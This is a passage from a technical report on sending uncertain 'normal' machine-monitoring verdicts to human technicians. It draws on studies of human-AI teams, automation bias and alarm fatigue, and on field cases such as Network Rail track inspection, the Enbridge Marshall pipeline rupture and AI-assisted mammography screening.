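Kim told the models to weigh both sources and not defer automatically to either, but this did not help. Accuracy was 76.1%, and the models made fewer harmful changes but missed more corrections. When Kim also reminded the models of their first answers, accuracy fell to 72.2%. Kim tested more reasoning effort on four of the models. Their unaided diagnoses improved by 5.2 points, but the combined ones improved by only 2.2, a gain too small to be certain.

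The prompt's wording may explain part of the result, because it described the tool's verdict as prior information and not physical evidence, which could have encouraged the models to discount it. Kim also chose a tool that disagreed with the language models often enough to make the test informative, so there may be less to gain from combining them elsewhere. On two sets of bearing recordings, the combination was reliably better than the stronger source in only one of 22 comparisons.

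Kim did not test learning to defer, in which a rule trained on past cases would choose between the two. The results show that two judges with different strengths won't necessarily combine well without such a rule. They also show that a weak comparison can easily mislead, since the gain of 12.8 points over the language models alone looks less impressive next to the tool's own score.

### Measuring joint performance

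The usual risk-coverage curve counts errors only among the cases that the model keeps, as if the deferred ones had disappeared. A joint curve also counts the person's errors:

joint error rate = (model's errors on kept cases + person's errors on deferred cases) ÷ all cases

An invented example divides 1,000 cases into four groups of 250, from lowest to highest model confidence. The model makes 100, 50, 20 and 5 errors in the four groups, and technicians would make 60, 40, 30 and 25.

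| Cases deferred | Error rate among kept cases | Joint errors | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 175 | 17.5% |
| 250 | 10% | 135 | 13.5% |
| 500 | 5% | 125 | 12.5% |
| 750 | 2% | 135 | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | – | 155 | 15.5% |

The joint error rate is lowest when the model defers half the cases, although the usual measure keeps improving as it defers more. Beyond half, deferral replaces the model's good verdicts with worse ones from the technician. Including the cost of reviews lowers the best number of deferrals further. Deferring the second group prevents ten errors in 250 reviews, so it isn't worthwhile if a review costs more than 4% of what an error costs.

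Konuk, Welch and colleagues drew such curves from real human judgements in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. They used ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres, with the true diagnosis from tissue samples. Sixty-six doctors assessed the scans, with about 14 assessing each examination. The researchers trained seven kinds of model, including deep ensembles and dropout networks, and deferred to the doctors on the patients each model was least sure about.

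All the joint systems did better than the doctors alone or the models alone. Referring more patients to doctors improved the results up to a point, then made them worse. On scans from unfamiliar devices, the joint systems' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 4% higher than the doctors' or the models', and the doctors had 75% less work. No uncertainty measure was clearly best. This is good evidence that routing by uncertainty alone can work when people are better at the cases that confuse the model. The evidence doesn't cover how doctors behave when they know that the software has referred a patient.

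For machines, an operator should draw separate curves for missed faults and false alarms because their costs are so different. The joint system has to beat both the model alone and the technicians alone. It should also beat deferring the same number of cases at random, which produces a straight line between the model's performance and the technicians' performance.

The best share of cases to defer to a person can change with the setting. Konuk and colleagues found that the joint systems needed more help from doctors at unfamiliar hospitals and with unfamiliar devices, and they warn that a cut-off chosen on familiar data may not suit a new site. An operator who moves the software to another building would therefore need technicians to judge a fresh sample of machines. The sample has to include machines about which the model is confident, so that the operator can tell at what level of confidence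 the technicians stop being the better judges.

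## What technicians do with the cases they receive

A technician sent to a machine on the inspection list can catch a missed fault only by recognising it. The Berkeley group assumed perfect technicians, and most studies of learning to defer simulate people whose accuracy follows a fixed rule. In experiments with real people, accuracy also depends on how rare the faults are and what the software has shown the reviewer. Little of this research was done in maintenance, so much of the evidence comes from factory inspection, medicine and the laboratory.

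### What a visit adds to the sensor readings

Monitoring software can check every machine every few seconds, which no maintenance team could do. A technician sees only a few machines a day, but can open them and take new measurements, and may know about recent work, such as a valve that a colleague replaced last week. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a workflow for pumps that combines automatic monitoring with human checks. If sensor readings or a plant operator's observations suggest a problem, staff check the data and inspect the plant before they order a repair.

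A new measurement can greatly change the estimated probability of a fault, as an invented example shows. Suppose the software gives a chiller a 10% chance of reduced condenser flow, or odds of 1 to 9. A technician uses a flow meter that detects 95% of real reductions and falsely indicates one in 2% of healthy chillers. A positive result multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 2, or 47.5, and raises the probability to 84%. A negative result lowers it to 0.6%. A colleague who studies the same sixteen readings at a desk has no new evidence, so if the software has used those readings well, the probability should stay at 10%.

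Shared evidence can even do harm if people count it twice. Suppose raised pressure triples the odds of a fault, taking the probability from 10% to 25%. A technician who notices the pressure, and then treats the software's score as separate evidence although it rests on the same pressure, triples the odds again and arrives at 50%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows how this kind of mistake affects a team. As the two partners' information overlaps more, the AI has to be better before its advice helps the person, and it sooner reaches the point where it does better alone than with the person. The pair beats both partners only between those two points, so more overlap narrows the range in which working together helps.

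Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found strong signs that people and classifiers struggle with the same wildlife photographs. An ensemble judged whether each photograph contained an animal and deferred the roughly 1% for which its score fell in an uncertain range. The researchers showed 80 of the deferred photographs to each of 198 people recruited online. Without seeing the ensemble's answer, people were right about 66% of the photographs that the ensemble had classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. A technician who can examine the machine in person is in a better position than these people, who had only the photograph, as the ensemble did.

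Technicians benefit from knowing what information the software has already used. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) notes that people often have no clear idea which information an algorithm has, so they may struggle to add what it lacks. A work order could list the measurements behind the score. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes measuring how much useful information each partner's decisions contain that the other has not used. If technicians' verdicts add almost nothing to the score, the technicians are probably just rereading the trace behind it.

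### Teams compared with the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the team did better.

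| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| … where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| … where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| … in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| … in tasks of creating something | +0.19 |

The last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The others show that AI usually helped people, but that on average the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger, would have done better than the two together.

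In one of the experiments, people identifying birds scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion. By this reasoning, a technician with a flow meter should improve on the software's diagnosis, and one who only rereads the sensor data may well make it worse.

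In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Deferral instead divides the cases between the person and the AI. Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their four results averaged +0.22, but with so few, that could easily be chance.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their evidence in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which supports dividing the work. However, this comparison is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

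For maintenance, the comparison with "people alone" makes sense only after a technician has reached the machine. No team of technicians could watch 10,000 cases, so the realistic alternative for monitoring is the software alone.

### Rare faults in a long queue

People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students sorted photographs of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew in advance what share of the cells was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. When it was higher, they missed a smaller percentage but raised more false alarms.

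This behaviour is partly reasonable. If faults are rare, a doubtful case is probably healthy, so a reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should lean towards "normal". But minimising the number of errors is the wrong aim where a missed fault is far worse than a false alarm.

The inspection list creates these conditions. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 cases, 42% of the alarms were real faults, compared with 8% of the uncertain negatives. A technician inspecting the uncertain negatives would therefore find faults about as rarely as the students who missed half of them. The effect may be weaker on site because a flow meter gives the same reading whatever the technician expects, but a technician who expects no fault might not use the meter at all.

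Asking several people and taking the majority view doesn't solve the problem. If each reviewer independently recognises 48.9% of the faults, a majority of three recognises 48.4% and a majority of seven 47.6%. In the students' data, too, the miss rate at 10% rose as the group grew. Sending a case for repair if either of two technicians suspects a fault would raise detection to 74% if their errors were independent. In practice, the two technicians would often miss the same faults, and false alarms would increase.

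A simpler remedy is to shorten the queue. Precision falls further down the list, as it did in the Berkeley group's eye-screening study, so raising the uncertainty cutoff saves visits and lets reviewers find faults in a larger share of the cases they see. However, nobody will then look for the faults below the cutoff.

#### Seeded test cases

Another remedy is to mix in cases with known answers. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two thirds of the images were new, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells. The rest were test images, and users learned the right answer after labelling each one. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the test images for some users and 50% for others.

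When 20% of the test images showed cancerous cells, individual users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells among the new images. When 50% did, users missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though the new images were the same. Rewards may explain some of the change. Users who gave yes-or-no answers were ranked on the leaderboard by their accuracy on the test images, so leaning towards "healthy" improved their rank only when cancerous cells were rare in those images too.

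Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no, which allowed the researchers to correct their answers afterwards:

log-odds after correction = α × log-odds before correction + β

They estimated α and β from the test images. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, for example, the correction triples the odds, so a rating of 30% becomes 56%. In the group whose test images were 20% cancerous, averages of nine individually corrected ratings still missed about 55% of the cancerous cells. A second correction, applied to the averages, reduced this to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Maintenance teams will rarely have nine opinions on one chiller, so they can expect less from this step than from the choice of test cases.

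Seeding known faults is easy when technicians review recordings at a desk, because the operator can add recordings of faults that earlier visits confirmed. It is harder on site, where an engineer could partly close a valve for an afternoon, much as the RP-1043 engineers cut the water flow by 10%. Each on-site test uses up a visit, but the results would help the operator estimate the technicians' detection rate, d, which is required for the inspection cost rule and can't be calculated from ordinary records. If technicians found 32 of 40 seeded faults, the estimate of d would be 80%, give or take about 12 percentage points.

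### The effect of a "normal" verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. It can make people act on false alarms or stop looking for faults that the system misses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found that people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag.

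*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) examined this in a laboratory version of factory inspection. In its second experiment, 30 people looked for a small fracture in photographs of 81 chocolate bars, with five seconds for each. Before each photograph, they saw a simulated AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". They missed 43% of the fractures when the verdict was "okay" and about a third when it was "faulty". Two thirds of the photographs contained a fracture, so the rarity of fractures can't explain the difference.

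It was partly sensible to use the verdict, because the AI was right more often than not. The verdict is much less useful on an inspection list. The software has called every uncertain negative "normal", so the word can't help the technician tell the listed machines apart and can only make them all look healthier.

It is less clear how strong the bias is among experienced staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. In each of those four, experts were doing tasks from their own work, and similar studies that did find the bias found much weaker evidence of it. Several of the studies with clear bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants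 corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. This may apply to technicians too, since opening up a chiller is considerably more work than changing a label.

The usual remedy is an independent first judgement. Herrmann recommends encouraging employees to consider what they would decide before they look at the AI's proposal. A technician could proceed as follows:

1. Inspect the machine and record a finding.
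2. Open the software's verdict and its reasons.
3. Take further measurements if the two disagree, then record a final finding.

Keeping both findings also lets the operator measure the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a measure of how often a system's wrong advice overturns a judgement that was correct at first. If technicians correctly suspected a fault in 40 machines that the software called normal, and dropped the suspicion in ten of them after seeing the verdict, the rate would be 25%. The operator would need to know the true condition of those machines to calculate the rate, so seeded cases would also be useful here.

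### What the work order should say

The technician needs some reason for the visit, and its wording can change the result. Bondi and colleagues varied the message in their wildlife experiment, showing each person 20 of the deferred photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both.

Accuracy was highest when people saw only the note, at 61.9%, compared with 58.4% with no message. Bondi and colleagues think that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture, but did not test this. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from an average of 60.2% to 57.8%. Showing it without the note raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the prediction was wrong.

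Given these two figures, showing the AI's predictions helps on balance only if it is right on more than 63% of the deferred cases (8.7 ÷ 13.8). The researchers had chosen photographs so that it was right about half the time. It was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred, so showing its predictions for all of them would probably still have done slight harm.

On an inspection list with 8% precision, the "normal" verdict is right for 92% of the machines. Showing technicians that verdict might well make them more accurate overall, but all the errors it caused would be missed faults, which the list is meant to catch. Overall accuracy is therefore the wrong basis for deciding what to show.

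A medical experiment also gives a reason to be careful with the note. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written descriptions of patients with severe trouble breathing and asked how they would treat them. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the researchers replaced all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the second group saw this message or would have seen it.

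| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more weight to the conditions for which they could see a prediction. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the rest, though the two groups also differed in age and training. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may also have affected the results.

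Participants in Bondi and colleagues' experiment answered one question about each picture, as a technician does when deciding whether a chiller is faulty, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had three questions and saw the AI's answer to some of them. A work order that gave the software's diagnosis for leaks and fouling but not for water flow would resemble the clinicians' task, and the technician might neglect the flow. It seems safer to leave out all the diagnoses at first and state that the software could not rule out a fault.

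#### Showing where to look

A system can also show which part of the evidence led to its verdict. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested this in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) with one shift of workers at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker checked 200 product images with the help of an AI quality score. Some workers saw only the score, while others also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas where the AI suspected a defect.

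| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on defective products and the accuracy on good ones. The heatmap helped workers a great deal without making them spend longer on each image. But workers who saw it did only slightly better than the AI alone, and those who saw only the score did clearly worse.

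Senoner and colleagues repeated the test with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without it. They overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions with the heatmap and 57.7% without it. So a heatmap can help people check the AI's predictions, but it can also make them more likely to accept wrong ones.

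The effect of a highlight depends on whether it is in the right place. In the chocolate experiment by Müller and colleagues, a box around the fracture cut the share of fractures that people missed from 33% to 2%, while a box around an intact bar raised it from 29% to 54%. Eye tracking showed that people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the photograph when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box.

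For an uncertain negative, the software has no fault to report. It could list the measurements that some members of the ensemble treated as signs of a fault, but these might lead the technician to the wrong part of the machine. A misleading hint would do less harm if the technician had already made a general inspection, which is another argument for recording a first judgement before reading the software's reasons.

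### Alarms that come to nothing

People who receive many false alarms begin to respond slowly or not at all. Most figures on this alarm fatigue come from medicine. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), on remote patient monitoring, cites research in which often more than 70% of alerts called for no action. Staff responded later, overrode more alerts and trusted the system less. *Project Hermes* (2026) cites override rates of 49% to 96% among healthcare staff for alerts such as drug interaction warnings. Staff may be right to dismiss most of these alerts, but they do harm when they dismiss real warnings along with the rest.

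Maintenance staff have reported similar trouble. Herrmann studied a German car manufacturer where a new predictive-maintenance system produced many false warnings during testing. The plant operator had to inspect the equipment after each warning, and the false ones threatened to erode trust in the system. Operators coped by collecting warnings and deciding which were urgent.

Adding uncertain negatives makes this worse. In the invented example, the machine is healthy in 58% of the visits to alarms. Including the second list raises the figure to 78%, even with technicians who recognise every fault. If the technicians don't know that most machines on the second list are expected to be healthy, they may conclude that the software has deteriorated and start to neglect the alarms too.

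Limiting the queue also helps here, because it keeps out the cases least likely to be faults. The operator can also tell technicians what to expect, for example that about one visit in twelve on the second list should find a fault. Regular reports of what those visits found, and what the faults would have cost, would give technicians a reason to keep making them. This advice follows from the causes of alarm fatigue, but nobody has yet tested it on lists of uncertain negatives.

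### How two firms handle alerts

Firms also have to decide who receives an alert, who may dismiss it and who changes the software afterwards. Herrmann described how firms do this in two case studies, first published in 2020 and 2023, and compared them in 2026. The studies are based on interviews and group discussions and don't report how many faults the systems found or missed.

In the chassis division of the car manufacturer, which has about 1,500 staff, the plant operator receives each warning, judges whether it matters and inspects the equipment. If a repair is necessary, the operator arranges the time and people for it and consults specialists where needed. The operator then documents what happened so that colleagues can look up similar cases and developers can improve the software. When a warning proves unfounded, or a machine breaks down without one, staff consider whether to change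 the thresholds.

Managers and operators disagreed about who should make such changes. Managers considered reserving them for a few "key users", partly because they feared that employees would adjust the thresholds to give themselves less work. Operators objected that key users would know too little about the individual machines. Herrmann describes an alternative in which operators and repair staff can make provisional changes, and a team that includes their supervisors reviews past cases before making any change permanent. The same dispute could easily arise over the review share, since lowering it is an easy way to reduce visits. A review of past cases would show how many confirmed faults a shorter list would have left out.

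The second firm makes pumps and monitors them for its customers. Its service team of technicians and data analysts acts on customers' complaints, trends in the data, warnings that a reading has passed a limit, and unusual patterns detected by a machine-learning system. The analysts work out which readings made a pattern unusual, and the technicians judge whether the pattern indicates a real problem or a rare but normal condition. Weekly meetings with the developers keep the software up to date.

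When the team understands a new kind of problem, it adds a rule for it to the conventional software. This takes extra work, but the software can then check for that specific problem and give a warning with a reason that anyone can read. An operator could do the same with uncertain negatives. If several turned out to be leaks with the same slight change in pressure, a rule could raise an alarm for that change.

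Herrmann also stresses that other departments have to be able to understand why an alarm was dismissed. For example, the service team needs to see why a plant operator overrode a warning. For uncertain negatives, the record should include what the technician measured, because "no fault found" could mean a thorough test or a quick look. The record should also stay open for some months. If the machine breaks down in that time, the operator can check whether the technician overlooked the fault or it developed later, and add the case to the seeded tests.

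## Evidence from working infrastructure

No railway, utility or pipeline company appears to have published results from using classifier disagreement to choose which equipment rated "normal" a technician should inspect. The evidence from working infrastructure is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from systems in which people review cases that software flagged for other reasons. The closest field test of rechecking "normal" verdicts is a German study of breast screening.

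### Replay, side-by-side trials and routine use

In a replay, researchers run software on recordings from machines whose condition they already know. They can count missed faults exactly, but nobody acts on the output. In a side-by-side trial, the software classifies live cases while staff carry on as before, which shows whether it works on current data. In routine use, people act on the output, so the results also depend on how staff respond to it. Nearly all the machine results described so far come from replays.

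Good results in a replay of recorded data do not guarantee good results on live data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a Google system that looks for cancer in mammograms. In a replay of 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, the system found 54% of the cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it influence anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the detection threshold. An operator who sets a threshold using recorded chiller readings might also have to reset it for a live building.

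### Recordings of real gearbox damage

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative and trustworthy fault diagnosis for mechanical systems*, built a system that resembles the inspection scheme and tested it partly on a wind-turbine gearbox with real damage. Three Bayesian neural networks process the same vibration signal, each with a different degree of smoothing. The between-member part of the entropy measures how much each network's answers vary from run to run. The system then either uses the least uncertain network's answer or gives the more certain networks more weight.

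If the uncertainty exceeds a limit based on past records, the case goes to a second system trained on different faults. A person sees the case only if the second system's verdict is also uncertain. The rule applies to every verdict, not only to "normal" ones.

In a laboratory test, the first system had been trained only on bearing faults and had to flag gear recordings as unfamiliar. It flagged about 1,000 cases. The second system, trained on gear faults, classified most of these and left 103 or 114 for people, depending on how the three networks' outputs were combined. Plain averaging left 308. However, plain averaging had the better overall F1 score, so part of the saving in human work came with more errors. The second system had also been trained on exactly the faults missing from the first system's training, so it would not help in the same way with a fault new to both.

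The recordings of real damage came from a test turbine at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Five vibration sensors recorded the gearbox when healthy and when several gears and bearings were damaged. Xu and colleagues trained their networks on the first two days of recordings and tested them on days three to ten. Every method became slightly less accurate over time, but theirs declined the slowest.

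The researchers also trained the networks on healthy recordings alone, so all the damage was unfamiliar. This is closer to what an operator faces with an unseen fault. The results were weaker and more erratic, and the researchers acknowledge that measuring uncertainty did not overcome the day-to-day changes in the data. The damage was real, but the test replayed recorded data and involved no technicians. The results do not show how many missed faults a list of uncertain negatives would have recovered.

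### Camera trains on British railways

Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, has used software in routine track inspection for years. Its Plain Line Pattern Recognition system films the track from moving trains and searches the images for defects. Network Rail's *Visual Track Inspections* (2019) describes five trains that work about 950 shifts a year and inspect the track every four weeks. Network Rail (2019) planned to cover 975,000 miles of track between 2019 and 2024, or about 200 miles a shift, which is far more than anyone could inspect on foot.

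The trains replace an imperfect human inspection. The railway has done more of its track work at night to keep workers away from moving trains, but poor light and the shadows from lamps make defects much harder to see. A fair test would therefore compare the faults the software misses with those a person misses when inspecting at night by lamplight.

Rail Technology Magazine's *Plain line pattern recognition* describes software that checks the fasteners holding the rails down, using cameras above the track and a second, angled set to confirm what the first set found. For joints between rails, the system measures the angle of the dip, and inspectors on the train examine the images only if that angle passes a threshold.

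If one train misses a defect, the next may still find it four weeks later. How much this helps depends on why the first train missed it. If a blurred image hides a defect on one pass in five, only one such defect in 125 will go undetected after three passes. But if the software cannot recognise that kind of defect, the software will miss it on every pass.

Network Rail guards against some of these blind spots with a fixed list of track that the system may not inspect. The list includes switches and crossings, certain types of fastening, and track that workers have painted white as a precaution in hot weather. People inspect these sections instead. This simple form of deferral needs no uncertainty score because the operator already knows where the software is unreliable. However, the list only protects against unfamiliar conditions that someone anticipated, such as white paint.

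Figures are hard to find for the share of defects missed by the camera trains, by automated track inspection in the United States, and by monitoring software for power lines and water networks.

### The Marshall pipeline rupture

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, spilling about 843,000 gallons of crude oil. Two years later, the clean-up had cost more than $767 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) that Enbridge had detected the crack five years earlier and left it in place. After the pipe burst, control-room staff misread the alarms for more than 17 hours.

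#### The decision not to dig

In 2005, an ultrasonic tool travelling through the pipe detected the 51.6-inch defect that later burst. Enbridge calculated the pressure at which the pipe would fail at each crack its tools found, and normally dug only if the result was below 796 pounds per square inch, the pressure of an earlier strength test. The result for this crack was above 796, so Enbridge in effect classified it as "normal" and did not dig it up.

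The tool could misjudge a crack's depth by 0.02 inches in a wall nominally 0.25 inches thick, and Enbridge's calculation made no allowance for this. The calculation also used the tool's reported wall thickness of 0.285 inches, which made the pipe seem stronger, and ignored the surrounding corrosion, which made the crack seem shallower than it was. The NTSB repeated the calculation and found that correcting any one of these errors would have put the crack on the list for excavation.

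The calculated failure pressure was also below 867, the stricter cut-off that Enbridge used for corrosion, so the crack had passed by less than 9%. If the company had ranked its "normal" verdicts by how close they were to the cut-off, as the average score does, this crack would probably have been high on the list.

An analyst at the inspection contractor first classified the defect as a cluster of small cracks, but a supervisor changed this to a single crack. Enbridge's rules required excavation if a cluster contained a crack longer than 2.5 inches, and the contractor later found one of 3.5 inches. But Enbridge had assessed the defect as a single crack. A rule to dig whenever an analyst and a supervisor disagreed would probably have caught the crack, although one case cannot show how many sound pipes the company would also have dug up.

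#### Seventeen hours of alarms

The pipe burst at 5:58 p.m., during the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once in the control room in Edmonton. More followed within five minutes, including a severe leak alarm from software that compares the oil entering the pipeline with the oil leaving it. The analyst responsible for that software attributed the alarm to column separation, in which a vapour bubble forms because oil does not completely fill the pipe. The alarm cleared by itself because the oil had stopped flowing. The operator and shift lead who took over that evening said nobody told them about the alarm.

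At 4:04 a.m. the new shift restarted the pipeline, and the leak alarms returned within eight minutes. Company rules required a shutdown if column separation lasted more than ten minutes, but staff followed a draft procedure that allowed more time and pumped for about an hour. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,000 gallons had reached the other end. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking".

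The analyst on duty called the alarm false because the software was unreliable during column separation. A supervisor approved another restart, and staff pumped for half an hour more, starting at 7:20 a.m. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the spilled oil.

At 10:16 a.m., a lead on the next shift asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipeline. The manager thought not, partly because nobody had phoned to report a leak. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but Enbridge did not know. The manager was willing to let the control room start the pipeline a third time. Before it could, a gas company worker called at 11:17 a.m. to report oil in a creek, and staff closed the nearest valves within about a minute.

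The leak-detection software had worked. Few of the staff had experienced a rupture, and column separation was a common cause of leak alarms, so the NTSB considered it natural that they assumed column separation. The analyst had also become the team's leader, although the company had not given him that role. But the land around Marshall was fairly flat, which made column separation less likely, and most of the oil was missing. Enbridge's procedure required an immediate shutdown and emergency notifications after three or more signs of a leak, whatever staff thought the cause was.

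Staff discussed the alarms repeatedly, but always from the same readings. It took 16 hours for anyone to suggest walking the line, the one step that would have produced new evidence. An operator using an inspection list could avoid this by requiring a physical measurement at the machine before anyone closes a case.

### A second look at "normal" mammograms

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read every set of mammograms independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 screening sites that added AI software to this routine. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023.

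The software gives each examination a score from 0 to 1. It labels the least suspicious examinations, a little over half, as "normal". About 1.5% score high enough for a feature called the safety net. The radiologist first reads these examinations without help. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious in one, an alert marks the area the software flagged and prompts a second look. The table covers the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

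| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score high enough for the safety net | 3,959 |
| Radiologist found nothing, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the group with the software. Eisemann and colleagues write that they would otherwise have gone undetected. This fits the overall results, since the safety net accounted for 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, and the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with the software, compared with 5.7 without it. The share of women recalled for more tests did not rise.

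In this non-randomised study, radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, and some preferred it for examinations labelled "normal". The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the plausible range for the increase in detection is still wide, from 6% to 31%. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the software. Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues will need two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

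*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports similar figures from another live rollout. After two radiologists had read each case, software acted as an extra reader and picked out cases for further review. This led to the detection of 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 cases.

PRAIM is encouraging for maintenance because rechecking a short, well-chosen list of cases found many that had been missed, in routine use by ordinary staff who could and did reject the alerts. But in PRAIM the software questioned a person's initial "normal" verdict, whereas with an inspection list the software makes the first judgment and a person checks it. The safety net also selects cases above a fixed suspicion score rather than cases where the software is uncertain, so the study provides no evidence about disagreement between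 ensemble members.

Checking an alert also takes a technician longer than a radiologist. Radiologists read half of the safety-net examinations in less than 99 seconds each, so they could easily handle 11 alerts for each cancer. Eleven visits to chillers could take a technician several days. However, a technician can take new measurements, while the radiologist has only the same images.

In PRAIM, radiologists also read the examinations that the software labelled "normal". Maintenance operators almost never have such a check on the cases their software is sure about. In both groups together, the radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 of these examinations, or about one in 5,800. The rate was 1.3 per 10,000 where at least one radiologist used the software and 2.3 where neither did. This difference is barely larger than chance would produce, and the two groups were not strictly comparable.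 Automation bias could also explain the lower rate, since radiologists spent a median of only 16 seconds on examinations with the label.

### Auditing the "certain" verdicts

To estimate how many faults were missed among machines on neither list, an operator has to inspect a random sample of those machines as thoroughly as the listed ones. The manager at Enbridge discovered that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that machines are free of faults.

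Suppose a share p of the remaining machines are faulty. The chance that n random inspections find no fault at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If the true rate is p, the chance that n inspections find nothing falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if n inspections find nothing, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n.

| Random inspections with no fault found | Upper limit on the fault rate |
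|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

It takes 3,000 inspections without a fault to show that no more than one machine in a thousand is faulty. If n inspections find one fault, the upper limit on the fault rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and with two faults it is about 6.3/n.

In the earlier invented example, 21 of the 9,181 machines outside both lists were faulty. An audit of 500 of them would miss all 21 about a third of the time. The operator could then conclude only that fewer than about 55 of these machines were faulty. At 200 a visit, 3,000 inspections would cost 600,000, almost as much as the operator saved by using the list to find 31 faults. A team doing ten audits a week would need nearly six years, and by then the software and many of the machines would have changed.

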